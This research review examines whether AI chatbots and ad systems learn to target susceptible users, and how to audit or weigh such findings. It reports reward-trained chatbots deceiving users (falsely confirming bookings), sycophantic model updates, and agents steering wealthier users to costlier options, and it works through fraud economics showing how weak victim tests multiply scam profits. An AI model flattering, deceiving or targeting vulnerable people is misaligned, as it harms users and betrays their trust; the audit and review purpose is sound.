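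The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that kept the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy chats, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful replies, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline replies that remained.

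In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Without a filter, the model learned to tell users falsely that the booking had succeeded. Filtering led it to talk users out of the booking instead, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at detecting as a problem.

Standard tests also missed the targeting. On public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model. The benchmark questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

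It is unclear how much of this carries over to real people. The ratings came from a language model's idea of what a gullible person would like, and the trait predicted the ratings more reliably than it would in real life. The models were also small, although the researchers found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge and did not estimate how often it does.

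### Training on feedback from real users

Companies train chatbots on real users' feedback, and this changes how the chatbots behave. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji. They then used its predictions as one of three rewards for a chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the strongest heart reward received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its tone became more "bubbly", and too much of this training produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The heart predictor also sometimes gave lower scores to correct refusals.

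Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, and the hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, including those where people bond with the AI. So a small group of users may have a large influence on what the chatbot learns to do. The 28% is an average, however, and cannot show whether the chatbot behaved differently towards that group.

A more public failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified the sycophancy. The company's prepared tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was off,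 but OpenAI launched anyway. It also found that memory, which lets ChatGPT carry information about a user from one chat to the next, sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general. Information stored this way could reveal a user's traits.

Real users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering Claude conversations, which suggests that their approval can reward the wrong behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but on invented prompts it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Replacing users' ratings with a preference model therefore does not reliably remove the incentive to disempower users.

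Some companies give users' reactions only a minor role in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to make people chat more. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long randomised tests, with one measure rising by as much as 19.4%. The main reward came from trained annotators because users' reactions were too noisy, but the team did select training examples using predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up.

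These results show that the conditions for chatbots to single out susceptible users exist: rewards from real users, approval for harmful replies, and systems that have a good deal of information about the user. None of the results shows a deployed chatbot doing this.

### Advertising systems

Chatbots mostly tailor what they say to whoever uses them, but advertising systems also choose who sees each advert. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that, according to internal Meta documents Reuters had reviewed, people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them because Meta's system tries to match adverts to users' interests (collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*).

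The documents also give a sense of the scale:

- In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods.
- It estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year.
- It banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged other likely scammers higher prices to discourage them.

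Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, and said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. Stone also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. He said that in tests of the higher prices, scam reports had declined and advertising revenue had fallen slightly.

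The matching works against fraud victims even if everyone at Meta wants to prevent this. The system records a click on an advert promising impossible returns only as interest, and responds as it would to a click on an advert for running shoes. A fraudster who might otherwise have to buy data about likely victims can let the platform find them. Still, clicking on a scam advert doesn't necessarily mean losing money, and Reuters gives no figure for how many more scam adverts these users see. Raising the price should reduce the number of scam adverts, but it would not by itself change who sees the rest.

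#### Adverts chosen from conversations

Conversations with chatbots could give advertising systems far more information than clicks do. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites Meta's October 2025 notice that it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalise recommendations in its apps, including adverts. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. Google brought adverts to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by that December.

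An advert can match a conversation's topic without targeting the user's susceptibility. The worry is that a reward for clicks does not distinguish between matching the topic and targeting susceptibility. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered an imaginary free chatbot that chose adverts from intimate disclosures. They said it might show casino promotions to someone who confided a gambling problem, and predatory loans to someone in debt. Meta's scam adverts suggest how these predictions could come true without anyone intending it.

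Conversation also appears to be an effective way to sell. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive chatbot led substantially more participants to pick randomly sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. When participants could keep the book or take a dollar, those who had chosen with the chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep it, so the experiments don't show that they made worse choices. Users may be able to protect themselves with a short request. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the best of four such requests cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models. But users have to suspect that an answer is sponsored before they try this, and those who trust the chatbot most may be the least likely to suspect it.

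### What remains for a reviewer to judge

Publication rules don't cover a pattern that exists only in a model's weights or an advertising system's records. Deleting the conversations a chatbot learned from would not undo its training. Laws against exploiting vulnerability may still apply, because they concern what a system does to people, whether or not anyone has published a finding.

The knowledge also doesn't necessarily stay inside the system. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* describes research in which language models inferred people's political affiliation, employment status and education from the adverts those people had been shown. Anyone able to record a person's adverts could therefore recover part of what the delivery system had learned.

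A company's release committee has more power than an editor, since it can delay a model or change its training. It should ask what the reward was, who gave it and what the model could see about that person. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't adapt to that annotator's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A company that wants to use customers' ratings in training could hide user profiles at that stage, although the conversations may reveal enough for the model to adapt to individual users.

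### Testing a system with matched users

An auditor can look for learned targeting directly by creating pairs of test users who differ in only one respect, having them make the same request, and comparing the system's answers.

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, used this design on personal AI agents that book flights, choose health insurance or recommend graduate programmes. They created 32 fictional users, all called Alex, covering every combination of five two-valued traits: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every agent chose from the same 200 options at fixed prices. The researchers measured the gap

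Δ = E[price | wealthy] − E[price | poor]

where "price" is the average price of the options that the agent recommended. Eight of the 13 models recommended dearer options to wealthier users without any instruction to do so. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance.

A price gap is not necessarily harmful, since wealthier people may prefer a better seat. So the researchers also had users ask for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap shrank to about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

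Hiding the financial data largely removed the gaps, but hiding other traits often left them in place or widened them. GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew by 40% when employment was hidden. Some agents also worked out a user's wealth from emails unrelated to the purchase.

The trait in this audit was wealth, and nobody knows whether a reward taught the agents to behave this way. For susceptibility, an auditor could vary how much the test users trust AI and replace price with h, the share of replies that encourage something harmful. If the auditor also has a copy of the model from before its training on user feedback, the effect of that training is

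[h(trusting) − h(wary)] after training − [h(trusting) − h(wary)] before training

If harmful replies to trusting users rose from 3% to 40% after feedback training while those to wary users stayed at 2%, the gap between the groups would have grown by 37 percentage points. Without a copy of the system from before that training, an auditor can show that the system treats people differently but not that the training caused it.

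Testing a chatbot on matched pairs of users, one with the trait that makes people susceptible and one without, finds rare targeting far more efficiently than sampling ordinary chats. If a chatbot harms only the susceptible 2% of its users, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of missing them all (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). With matched pairs, half the test users have the trait.

Each pair needs many runs, because chatbots' answers vary even when the request stays the same. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT and Google's products, and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. They advise auditors to test under the conditions consumers meet, which may differ from those of the developer interface. Tests should also run for several turns, since the model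 in Williams and colleagues' experiment could identify gameable users from conversation alone.

An auditor could set up identical test accounts, have half of them click on suspicious adverts, and count how many such adverts each group then receives. This would quantify the pattern in Meta's documents.

The hardest part is choosing which trait to vary. An outside auditor who varied trust would have missed a model that responded to favourite colours. The operator can instead collect the harmful replies from its own logs and look for what the recipients have in common. If the search succeeds, it produces a written finding about who is susceptible, which needs the same scrutiny as any other.

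## Testing whether the differences between people are real

A reviewer can compare a new finding from chatbot conversations with decades of psychological research on who is easy to persuade. For most traits, though, the earlier evidence is mixed or comes from a different kind of persuasion, so the finding also has to pass some statistical checks.

### Thinking a message through or relying on cues

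According to two long-standing theories, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, people who think a message through respond to the quality of its arguments, while those who lack the time, interest or ability rely on cues such as how expert, likeable or confident the speaker seems. Carrillo and colleagues note that chatbots can persuade in both ways, since they produce reasons on demand and also sound fluent, polite and confident.

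According to these theories, the same trait can make a person easier or harder to persuade, depending on the message. Someone who enjoys thinking should see through a bad argument but be persuaded by a good one. A claim that thoughtful people are persuadable is incomplete without a description of how good the arguments were. The theories can also explain almost any result after the fact, so agreement with them adds little support to a finding unless the researchers predicted it.

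### Need for cognition and the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale

The most detailed evidence on chatbots comes from four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, published in November 2026. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options, one of them correct. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. The researchers had told the advisor which answer to defend. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was allowed to make things up.

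In the first experiment, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about. The advisor persuaded participants 79% of the time, about as often when arguing for false answers as for true ones. In the third experiment, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Talking with the advisor still led 42% of participants to give up the right answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message naming the wrong answer.

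Participants in these three experiments also completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (Modic et al., 2018), a questionnaire with ten subscales for traits that earlier research had associated with being easy to persuade. Within single experiments, scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. When the three experiments were pooled, the advisor's success rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in score (p = 0.005).

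Need for cognition accounted for most of this. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 points less likely to be persuaded. It was the only one of the ten subscales tested to have a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and only on changes in confidence (p = 0.009). Its effect on whether people switched answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Participants filled in the scale after their conversations, so being talked out of correct answers might have affected how they described their own thinking.

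Talk2AI found the opposite, that people with more need for cognition reported more change. Argument quality could explain the conflict. Talk2AI's models criticised people's reasoning, which someone who likes hard problems might find useful, while GPT-4.5 often had to defend something false. If so, need for cognition should protect people mainly against false answers. The advisor experiments allowed a comparison between true and false answers, but the pooled analysis only adjusted for whether the answer was true and did not report separate results. Alternatively, people who enjoy thinking may just be more willing to say that a conversation made them think.

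Even if the trait's effect is real, it is small compared with the effect of the situation. In the third experiment, some participants learned after each question whether the advisor had been right. An advisor that had been right all four times persuaded 67% of them on the last question, while one that had been wrong every time persuaded 21%. This 46-point difference compares with a difference of about 8 points between people one standard deviation above average on the scale and people one below.

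### Agreeableness and extraversion

In Talk2AI, agreeable and extraverted people reported more opinion change. One might expect this of agreeable people, since they like to avoid conflict. But Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, tested political messages on 1,199 Americans and got a different result for agreeableness.

Each participant gave an opinion on two issues, free trade and slowing the economy to fight climate change. They then read a counterargument to their own position, attributed to a neutral expert report, and answered again. On each issue, about 43% moved towards the counterargument, nearly half gave the same answer and 8 or 9% moved the other way. Of those who moved towards it, more than a quarter switched sides.

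Among people whose opinions shifted, agreeable people were consistently less likely to change sides, although Nai and colleagues had predicted that they would be easier to persuade. The researchers suggest that agreeable people may soften an opinion to avoid an argument without really changing it. Extraverts whose opinions shifted were more likely to change sides, although they had rated the counterarguments as less reasonable than others did. So measuring how convincing people find a message can produce a different result from measuring whether they change sides.

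Agreeableness might be linked to both results if agreeable people shift a little and then overstate how much they shifted. Both studies also measured personality coarsely, using ten-question tests with two questions for each trait. One of Talk2AI's two questions on agreeableness, listed in the data paper by Carrillo and colleagues, asks whether the person generally trusts others. That makes it harder to separate agreeableness from trust in AI, the study's main finding.

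The political experiment also has a weakness, because everyone saw a counterargument, which makes it hard to separate persuasion from inconsistent answering. Some people give different answers when asked the same question twice, and someone who starts near the end of a scale can mostly move in one direction, which in this experiment was always towards the counterargument. Nai and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for how extreme each opinion was. But they also excluded everyone who moved away from the counterargument, so an inconsistent respondent who happened to move towards it counted as persuaded, while one who moved away was left out. The link between extraversion and crossing over could partly mean that extraverts answer less consistently.

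### Trust in the source

Research on persuasion between people has long found that a message works better when its source seems honest and credible. Trust in AI is therefore a plausible predictor of who is persuadable, and it is unsurprising that Talk2AI ranked it as the strongest. *Train Yourself as an LLM* is the main evidence against trust as a predictor. In that study, a chatbot asked 274 Americans for a charity donation, asked them for money with no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. The study measured whether they agreed to pay or picked the recommended hotel.

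For each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, the odds of being persuaded rose by an estimated 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% lower to 39% higher. The study therefore does not settle whether trust matters. For someone three points more trusting than another person, the interval runs from odds about 27% lower (0.90³ ≈ 0.73) to odds about 2.7 times as high (1.39³ ≈ 2.7). A bank would want to know where in that range the true effect lies before deciding whom to warn.

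The two studies also compared trust with different outcomes. Talk2AI used people's own ratings of how far they had changed, and the training study used their choices. People's behaviour doesn't always match their trust. In the first advisor experiment, participants rated the advisor that had been wrong every time at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it persuaded them on 61% of last questions. Trust may predict what people say about a chatbot's influence better than it predicts what they do.

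The request for money is the closest any of these experiments comes to a scam. About a third of the participants who had not had the training agreed to pay. They knew that no money would change hands, but the researchers asked them to act as if the request were real. The analysis of trust combined all three requests, so it doesn't show whether trusting people were more likely to agree to pay the scammer. The most dangerous and most useful finding would be a trait that predicts who falls for a fraudulent chatbot, and there is no good evidence that any of the traits discussed here does.

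### Prior conviction and expertise

People's initial confidence is a better-supported predictor of how persuadable they are. In all four advisor experiments, people who began more confident were harder to win over. This protection worked mainly for people whose first answer was correct. Among them, the model's estimated success fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among people whose first answer was wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%, which could be due to chance. This is encouraging, but 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

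People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade.

How sure someone is depends on both the person and the question. The same person can be very hard to persuade about vaccines and easy to persuade about pensions. Unsure people are probably easier to persuade, but a persuader could not use that finding to build one list of targets that works for every subject.

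### Age and cognitive decline

Talk2AI found no important link between age and reported opinion change, but it recruited nobody over 69, so its result does not rule out that older people are easier to influence. The three advisor experiments that used the susceptibility scale recruited students with an average age of about 21. The training study included some people over 65 but did not use age as a predictor.

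None of these studies measured cognitive decline, which is a separate matter from age, and their quality controls would tend to remove people who have it. The advisor experiments and the training study excluded participants who failed attention checks, and Talk2AI kept only those who completed four weekly sessions and all 116 survey responses. These rules are sensible for getting clean data, but the resulting samples would rarely include people whose memory is failing, who may be at much greater risk from a persistent fraudster than any of these results suggest.

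### Evidence that people respond alike

The main evidence against large differences in how persuadable people are comes from political advertising. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 randomised experiments on adverts from the 2016 US presidential campaign. The effects were small on average and similar across different kinds of viewers. If some groups were much easier to persuade than others, 59 experiments would probably have shown it.

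The result may not carry over to conversations with AI. If an advert moves the average viewer by one point, a group that is twice as persuadable moves by two, and that one-point difference is hard to detect and hardly worth exploiting. Conversations with AI typically move people by 5 to 15 points, so a group that is twice as persuadable would move 5 to 15 points more than average.

People may also differ more in how they take part in a conversation than in how they watch an advert. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which a language model tried to change people's opinions on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more than those who believed they were talking to a person. In pilot studies, people said they saw little point in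 trying to change an AI's position because they thought it was fixed. If people hold this belief to different degrees, a conversation could reveal differences between them that an advert would not.

The advisor experiments give this idea little support, though they didn't test it directly. In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to another participant instead of a model. About half of them thought their advisor was an AI. Those who did gave way 51% of the time, compared with 47% for those who guessed correctly that it was a person.

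In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in how people's beliefs changed during a conversation. GPT-5 argued against each participant's view on a question such as whether social media make people stupid, and participants re-rated their belief after every message. The researchers sorted 84 of these conversations into two patterns. In 44, the participant's belief hardly changed, with an average shift of 0.04 on the study's scale. In the other 40, it changed a lot early on and then partly reversed, ending with an average shift of 0.44.

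This result may not reflect a real split between persuadable and unpersuadable people. The sorting method, k-means clustering, divides data into as many groups as the analyst asks for, even if the data form one continuous spread. Each participant also had only one conversation, about one claim. The 40 who moved may have had weak views on that claim, and might have been in the other group on a different day. Finding stable differences would take at least two conversations per person, on different subjects.

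The evidence so far suggests that conversations change people more than adverts do, and by more varied amounts, but that the traits researchers usually measure explain little of the variation. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck concluded that effects are small and similar across measured groups. The finding that effects are small seems not to carry over to conversations, but the finding that they are similar across groups may hold up better. Even the advisor experiments, which had very large effects, found a gap of only a few points for each standard deviation on a scale built to find persuadable people.

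### Whether Talk2AI measured persuadability

Talk2AI is the best test case for the statistical checks because its main finding is easy to repeat and its data and code are public. The most important check is for a comparison group. Let Y be how far a person's opinion moves, let D be 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for people who did not, and let X be their trust in AI. A simple model is

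Y = a + bD + cX + dDX + error

Here b is the effect of the conversation on someone with a trust score of zero, and c is how much more a trusting person's answers move anyway, without persuasion. The finding depends on d, the extra effect of the conversation for each additional point of trust. In Talk2AI everybody had a conversation, so D was always 1, and the data can only reveal the sum c + d. These invented figures show how misleading that can be:

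| Average reported change | Low trust | High trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a conversation about the topic | 15 | 30 |
| After a conversation about something else | 10 | 25 |
| Effect of the persuasion | 5 | 5 |

Without the second row, trusting people look twice as persuadable. With it, the persuasion has the same effect on both groups.

A conversation about an unrelated subject is a practical control. Moore and colleagues had some participants rate their belief in one claim while discussing something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The persuasive conversations changed beliefs more than these did, so at least part of the change was real.

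A study with a comparison group needs many more participants to compare kinds of people than to measure an average effect. Suppose that half the participants get the persuasive conversation and that half the people in each group have high trust. The standard error of the difference between the high-trust and low-trust effects is then twice that of the average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many. If 300 participants are enough to show that a chatbot persuades, it could take 4,800 to show that its effects on trusting and wary people differ by half the average effect. With a few hundred participants per study, the conflicting findings on trust and need for cognition are what one would expect even if each trait had a modest, consistent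 effect.

#### What the models were trying to do

Talk2AI's models criticised people's arguments without being told which opinion to promote. The main question, "How much has this conversation changed your opinion", didn't cover the direction of the change either, so a participant who began to doubt the case for climate action could give the same answer as one who became keener on it.

A fraudster or a campaign wants to move people in a particular direction, and the traits that matter for that could be quite different. In the advisor experiments, flattery was the only tactic in the persuader's first message that correlated with later success, whereas Talk2AI's models opened with criticism. So the finding about trust describes, at most, who reports being influenced by a critical chatbot.

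#### Self-reports and generous raters

Asking people how much they have changed is easy, but it relies on them to remember their earlier view and report the difference honestly. The researchers already have material for a better measure. Besides their opening statements, participants wrote at least 50 words on the topic after each conversation. Independent raters who did not know a person's trust score could read the two texts in random order and judge the position each one expresses. Some of the closing texts may be unusable. One sample record in the data paper is an impersonal account of the causes of climate change, with a bulleted list, and looks more like pasted reference text than an opinion.

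People also use rating scales differently, and some give high numbers to almost everything. Let g be a person's generosity as a rater, and suppose that it adds equally to their answers about trust (T) and about opinion change (C) and is unrelated to their true values. Then

Cov(T + g, C + g) = Cov(T, C) + Var(g)

The variance of g is positive if people differ in generosity, so trust and change will appear related even if their true covariance, Cov(T, C), is zero. If generosity accounts for 20% of the variation in each set of answers, it alone produces a correlation of 0.2.

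Talk2AI is vulnerable to this problem. On its trust questionnaire, a high number always means more trust, so agreeing with every statement gives a high score. Carrillo and colleagues removed participants who gave the same answer to all 24 questions about trust, thinking style and personality, but this would not remove someone who alternated between 4 and 5. The filter also did not cover the sliders for opinion change and the other outcomes. Trust was the strongest predictor of both opinion change and how human the model seemed. A tendency to give high ratings would produce this pattern, but real influence could too.

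One test is whether trusting participants also rated their conviction in their initial arguments highly. If they reported both more change and more conviction, a tendency to give high ratings would be the likelier explanation. A new study could ask participants to rate how much their opinion had changed on a subject they never discussed, then subtract that rating from the one for the subject they did discuss.

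Another problem is that 69 of the 770 participants had never heard of language models such as ChatGPT when they registered. Carrillo and colleagues excluded them when checking the trust questionnaire, because they could not have had an attitude toward something they didn't know existed, but kept them in the dataset. Rerunning the analysis without them would take a few minutes.

#### Four rows per person

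Treating Talk2AI's 3,080 rows of data, four for each participant, as 3,080 separate people makes the results look too precise. The mixed model's figures imply that about 46% of the variation in reported change that its measured features leave unexplained comes from steady differences between people. For a trait that stays the same from week to week, the usual correction is to divide the number of rows by

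1 + (4 − 1) × 0.46 = 2.38

which leaves the equivalent of about 1,300 independent answers. The mixed model's personal baselines deal with this, but the random forest has no such adjustment.

The risk for the forest is that cross-validation may test it on people whose other conversations it was trained on. A participant's age, household size, education and personality scores together almost identify them. If three of Anna's conversations are in the training data, the forest can learn that people with her combination of traits report a change of about 70. It will then predict the change in her fourth conversation well without learning anything about other trusting people. If conversations are assigned at random to five parts, 99% of test conversations would have at least one other conversation by the same person in the training data (1 − 0.2³ ≈ 0.99).

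Carrillo and colleagues report using five-fold cross-validation in scikit-learn but don't say whether they kept each person's rows in the same fold. By default, the library splits a table in row order. If the researchers used that setting on a table sorted by participant, nearly everyone's rows would have stayed together by luck. If the table was sorted by week, or they shuffled it, the forest was often tested on people whose other rows were in its training data. Its R² of 0.34 for opinion change would then overstate how well it could predict opinion change in new people.

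Assigning all of a participant's data to the same part would fix this, and scikit-learn can do it with a one-line change. If R² stayed near 0.34, the forest would have found patterns that apply to new people. If it fell towards the 0.17 that the mixed model's measured features explain, much of the apparent advantage of machine learning would have come from recognising participants. Only the new figure is relevant to a fraudster choosing among strangers, though a company with a long record of each user might care more about the original.

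Two other choices probably made the forest's predictions look better than they were. Carrillo and colleagues picked the features that gave the highest cross-validated R² and then reported a cross-validated R² for those features on the same data. A stricter test would set some participants aside before choosing any features. The 58 candidate features also included properties of the conversations and of text that participants wrote afterwards. It is legitimate to use these to explain what happened, but nobody could use them to pick a person out before the first message. A fair test of selection would use only what the researchers knew beforehand, and would take trust scores from the first week because later scores could be a result of earlier conversations.

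#### Replication across topics

A trait that makes people persuadable in general should do so on more than one topic. Each Talk2AI participant discussed only one topic, so the data cannot show whether someone who changed their mind about climate change would also have changed it about health misinformation. The models' fit for each topic doesn't settle this either, because two topics can have the same R² even if trust matters in one and agreeableness in the other. A reviewer should ask for the size and direction of each trait's effect in each topic.

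Nai and colleagues gave every participant both issues. Extraversion clearly predicted crossing over on free trade, but it was a much weaker predictor on the environment. They describe the results as similar apart from differences in size, but those differences were not trivial. In the advisor experiments, the susceptibility scale became a reliable predictor only after pooling. Pooling is a reasonable way to find a small effect, but it can also hide that a trait predicts persuasion in one setting and not in another.

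Anyone can run a demanding version of this test on the public Talk2AI data by fitting the forest to the climate and maths participants, predicting opinion change for the health participants, and repeating this with each topic left out in turn. Each person discussed only one topic, so nobody's data would appear in both the training and test sets. The test would still rely on self-reports, and it would lack a comparison group because every participant had a conversation. To find out whether trusting people are more persuadable, researchers would need to measure trust first, randomly assign people to a persuasive or an unrelated conversation on each of two subjects, and record something they do afterwards.

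## Calculating how much the finding would help someone who targets

Even if a finding passes these tests, and people who trust AI really are easier to persuade, a campaign or a fraudster might gain very little from knowing it. The gain depends on how accurately the finding picks out persuadable people, how much people differ in how easily they are persuaded, what share of them the targeter can approach, and what each approach costs.

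### The gain from choosing whom to approach

Imagine a campaign that can afford to talk to one person in ten. It could choose them at random, or it could score everyone with a model and choose the highest scorers. The targeting gain from using the scores is:

targeting gain = r × σ × i

Here r is the correlation between the effects the model predicts and the true effects, and σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the true effects. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the chosen people's average score lies above everyone's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, i is 0.80 for the top half, 1.40 for the top fifth, 1.755 for the top tenth and 2.67 for the top hundredth. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much a herd will improve if they breed only from the best animals.

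The formula assumes that true effects rise in a straight line with the scores, so a person who scores one standard deviation above average has a true effect r × σ above average. The chosen people score i standard deviations above average, so their average effect is r × σ × i above the average for everyone.

Suppose a conversation shifts opinions by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the correlation between predicted and actual shifts is 0.3. Targeting the tenth of people predicted to be most persuadable adds 0.3 × 3 × 1.755, or about 1.6 points. This raises the average shift among the people reached from 5 points to 6.6, a gain of about a third. A perfect model would add 5.3 points.

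The next table shows the gain in points from choosing the top tenth under other assumptions.

| Correlation (r) | Spread of 1 point | Spread of 3 points | Spread of 6 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 6.3 |

If the average effect is 5 points, targeting could add almost nothing or more than double the effect, depending on how much the effect varies between people. The 59 experiments on political adverts suggest that it varies little, but nobody has measured this variation well for conversations with AI.

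A researcher can measure the gain without knowing r or σ by scoring a new group of people, randomly assigning half of them to the persuasive conversation, and comparing the effect in the top-scoring tenth with the effect in the whole group. If a paper claims that its finding would be useful or dangerous for targeting, this comparison is the most informative result a reviewer can ask for.

The formula gives absurd results if people's ratings of their own opinion change are treated as effects of the conversation. Talk2AI's random forest predicted those ratings with an R² of 0.34, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58, and the ratings had a spread of about 31 points. Those figures imply a gain of 32 points from choosing the top tenth, more than twice the average effect of the frontier models in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

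The advisor experiments give a more believable figure. The advisor's success rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation on the susceptibility scale, which is a rough estimate of r × σ. Choosing the top tenth of scorers would therefore add about 6.8 points. Since the advisor persuaded 79% of people in the first experiment without targeting, that is a relative gain of less than a tenth, and the persuader would first have to get strangers to fill in a questionnaire.

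Choosing whom to contact helps much more when an approach puts some people off. In the insurance study, the rise in the top fifth of clients was about as large as the fall in the bottom fifth. If the clients in between followed the same pattern, contacting everyone would have achieved almost nothing.

The formula gives the gain per person reached, which can mislead about the total. In the example above, talking to the top 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 produces 6,600 points of opinion change, while talking to everyone produces 50,000. A campaign that could afford to talk to everyone would have no reason to choose among them, unless some people would react badly.

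### Why fraud is different

In the persuasion example, the spread was smaller than the average effect. In fraud, most people lose nothing and a few lose a lot, so the spread is many times the average. Even a weak test for potential victims can then multiply the fraudster's income.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works through the fraudster's accounts. Let d be the share of people who would pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of an approach that fails. Approaching everyone is profitable only if

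d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, for instance, the fraudster profits only if the net gain from each person who pays is more than 99 times the cost of an approach. Someone belongs in that 1% only if the fraudster can get their money and keep it, so being rich isn't enough.

Suppose that 1% of people would pay 100 and that each approach costs 2 in staff time. The net gain is 98, only 49 times the cost, so approaching everyone loses money. Now suppose that the fraudster has a test that catches 60% of the potential victims and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. For every 100,000 people, the accounts are:

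| | Approaching everyone | Approaching only flagged people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People approached | 100,000 | 10,500 |
| People who pay | 1,000 | 600 |
| Hit rate | 1% | 5.7% |
| Income | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost | 200,000 | 21,000 |
| Profit or loss | −100,000 | +39,000 |

This test multiplies the income per approach by 5.7, even though more than nine in ten of the people it flags would never pay. The correlation between being flagged and being a potential victim is only 0.16, about half the correlation in the persuasion example. The gain is large because the spread in income per person is almost 10, while the average is 1. A reviewer who dismissed a finding because of a low correlation could therefore badly underestimate its use for fraud, even if the same reasoning would be right for politics.

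At these prices, the test turns a loss into a profit only if between 0.34% and 2% of people would pay. Below that range the fraud loses money even with the test, and above it the fraud is profitable without the test. Above about 4.4%, the fraudster earns more by approaching everyone, because the test misses 40% of the victims. The fraudster also needs data on all 100,000 people to apply the test, and the profit disappears if buying and scoring that data costs more than 0.39 per person.

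Herley mainly argues that potential victims are safer when they are rarer. In one of his examples, a test ranks a random victim above a random non-victim 90% of the time, and the net gain from a victim is nine times the cost of an approach. When one person in ten is a potential victim, an attacker profits most by approaching 82% of the victims and 18% of everyone else. If potential victims are ten times rarer, with the same test and costs, the attacker profits most by approaching only about 34% of them. The number of people defrauded then falls by a factor of about 24, more than the tenfold drop in potential victims.

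When victims are very rare, the fraudster faces what Herley calls a Catch-22. He needs a large collection of past victims to learn to recognise new ones, but finding them is too expensive until he can recognise them. Published research could do the most harm here, because a dataset or a trained model could give him the examples he could not afford to collect. The research would have to cover who pays fraudsters, though, rather than who changes their opinions.

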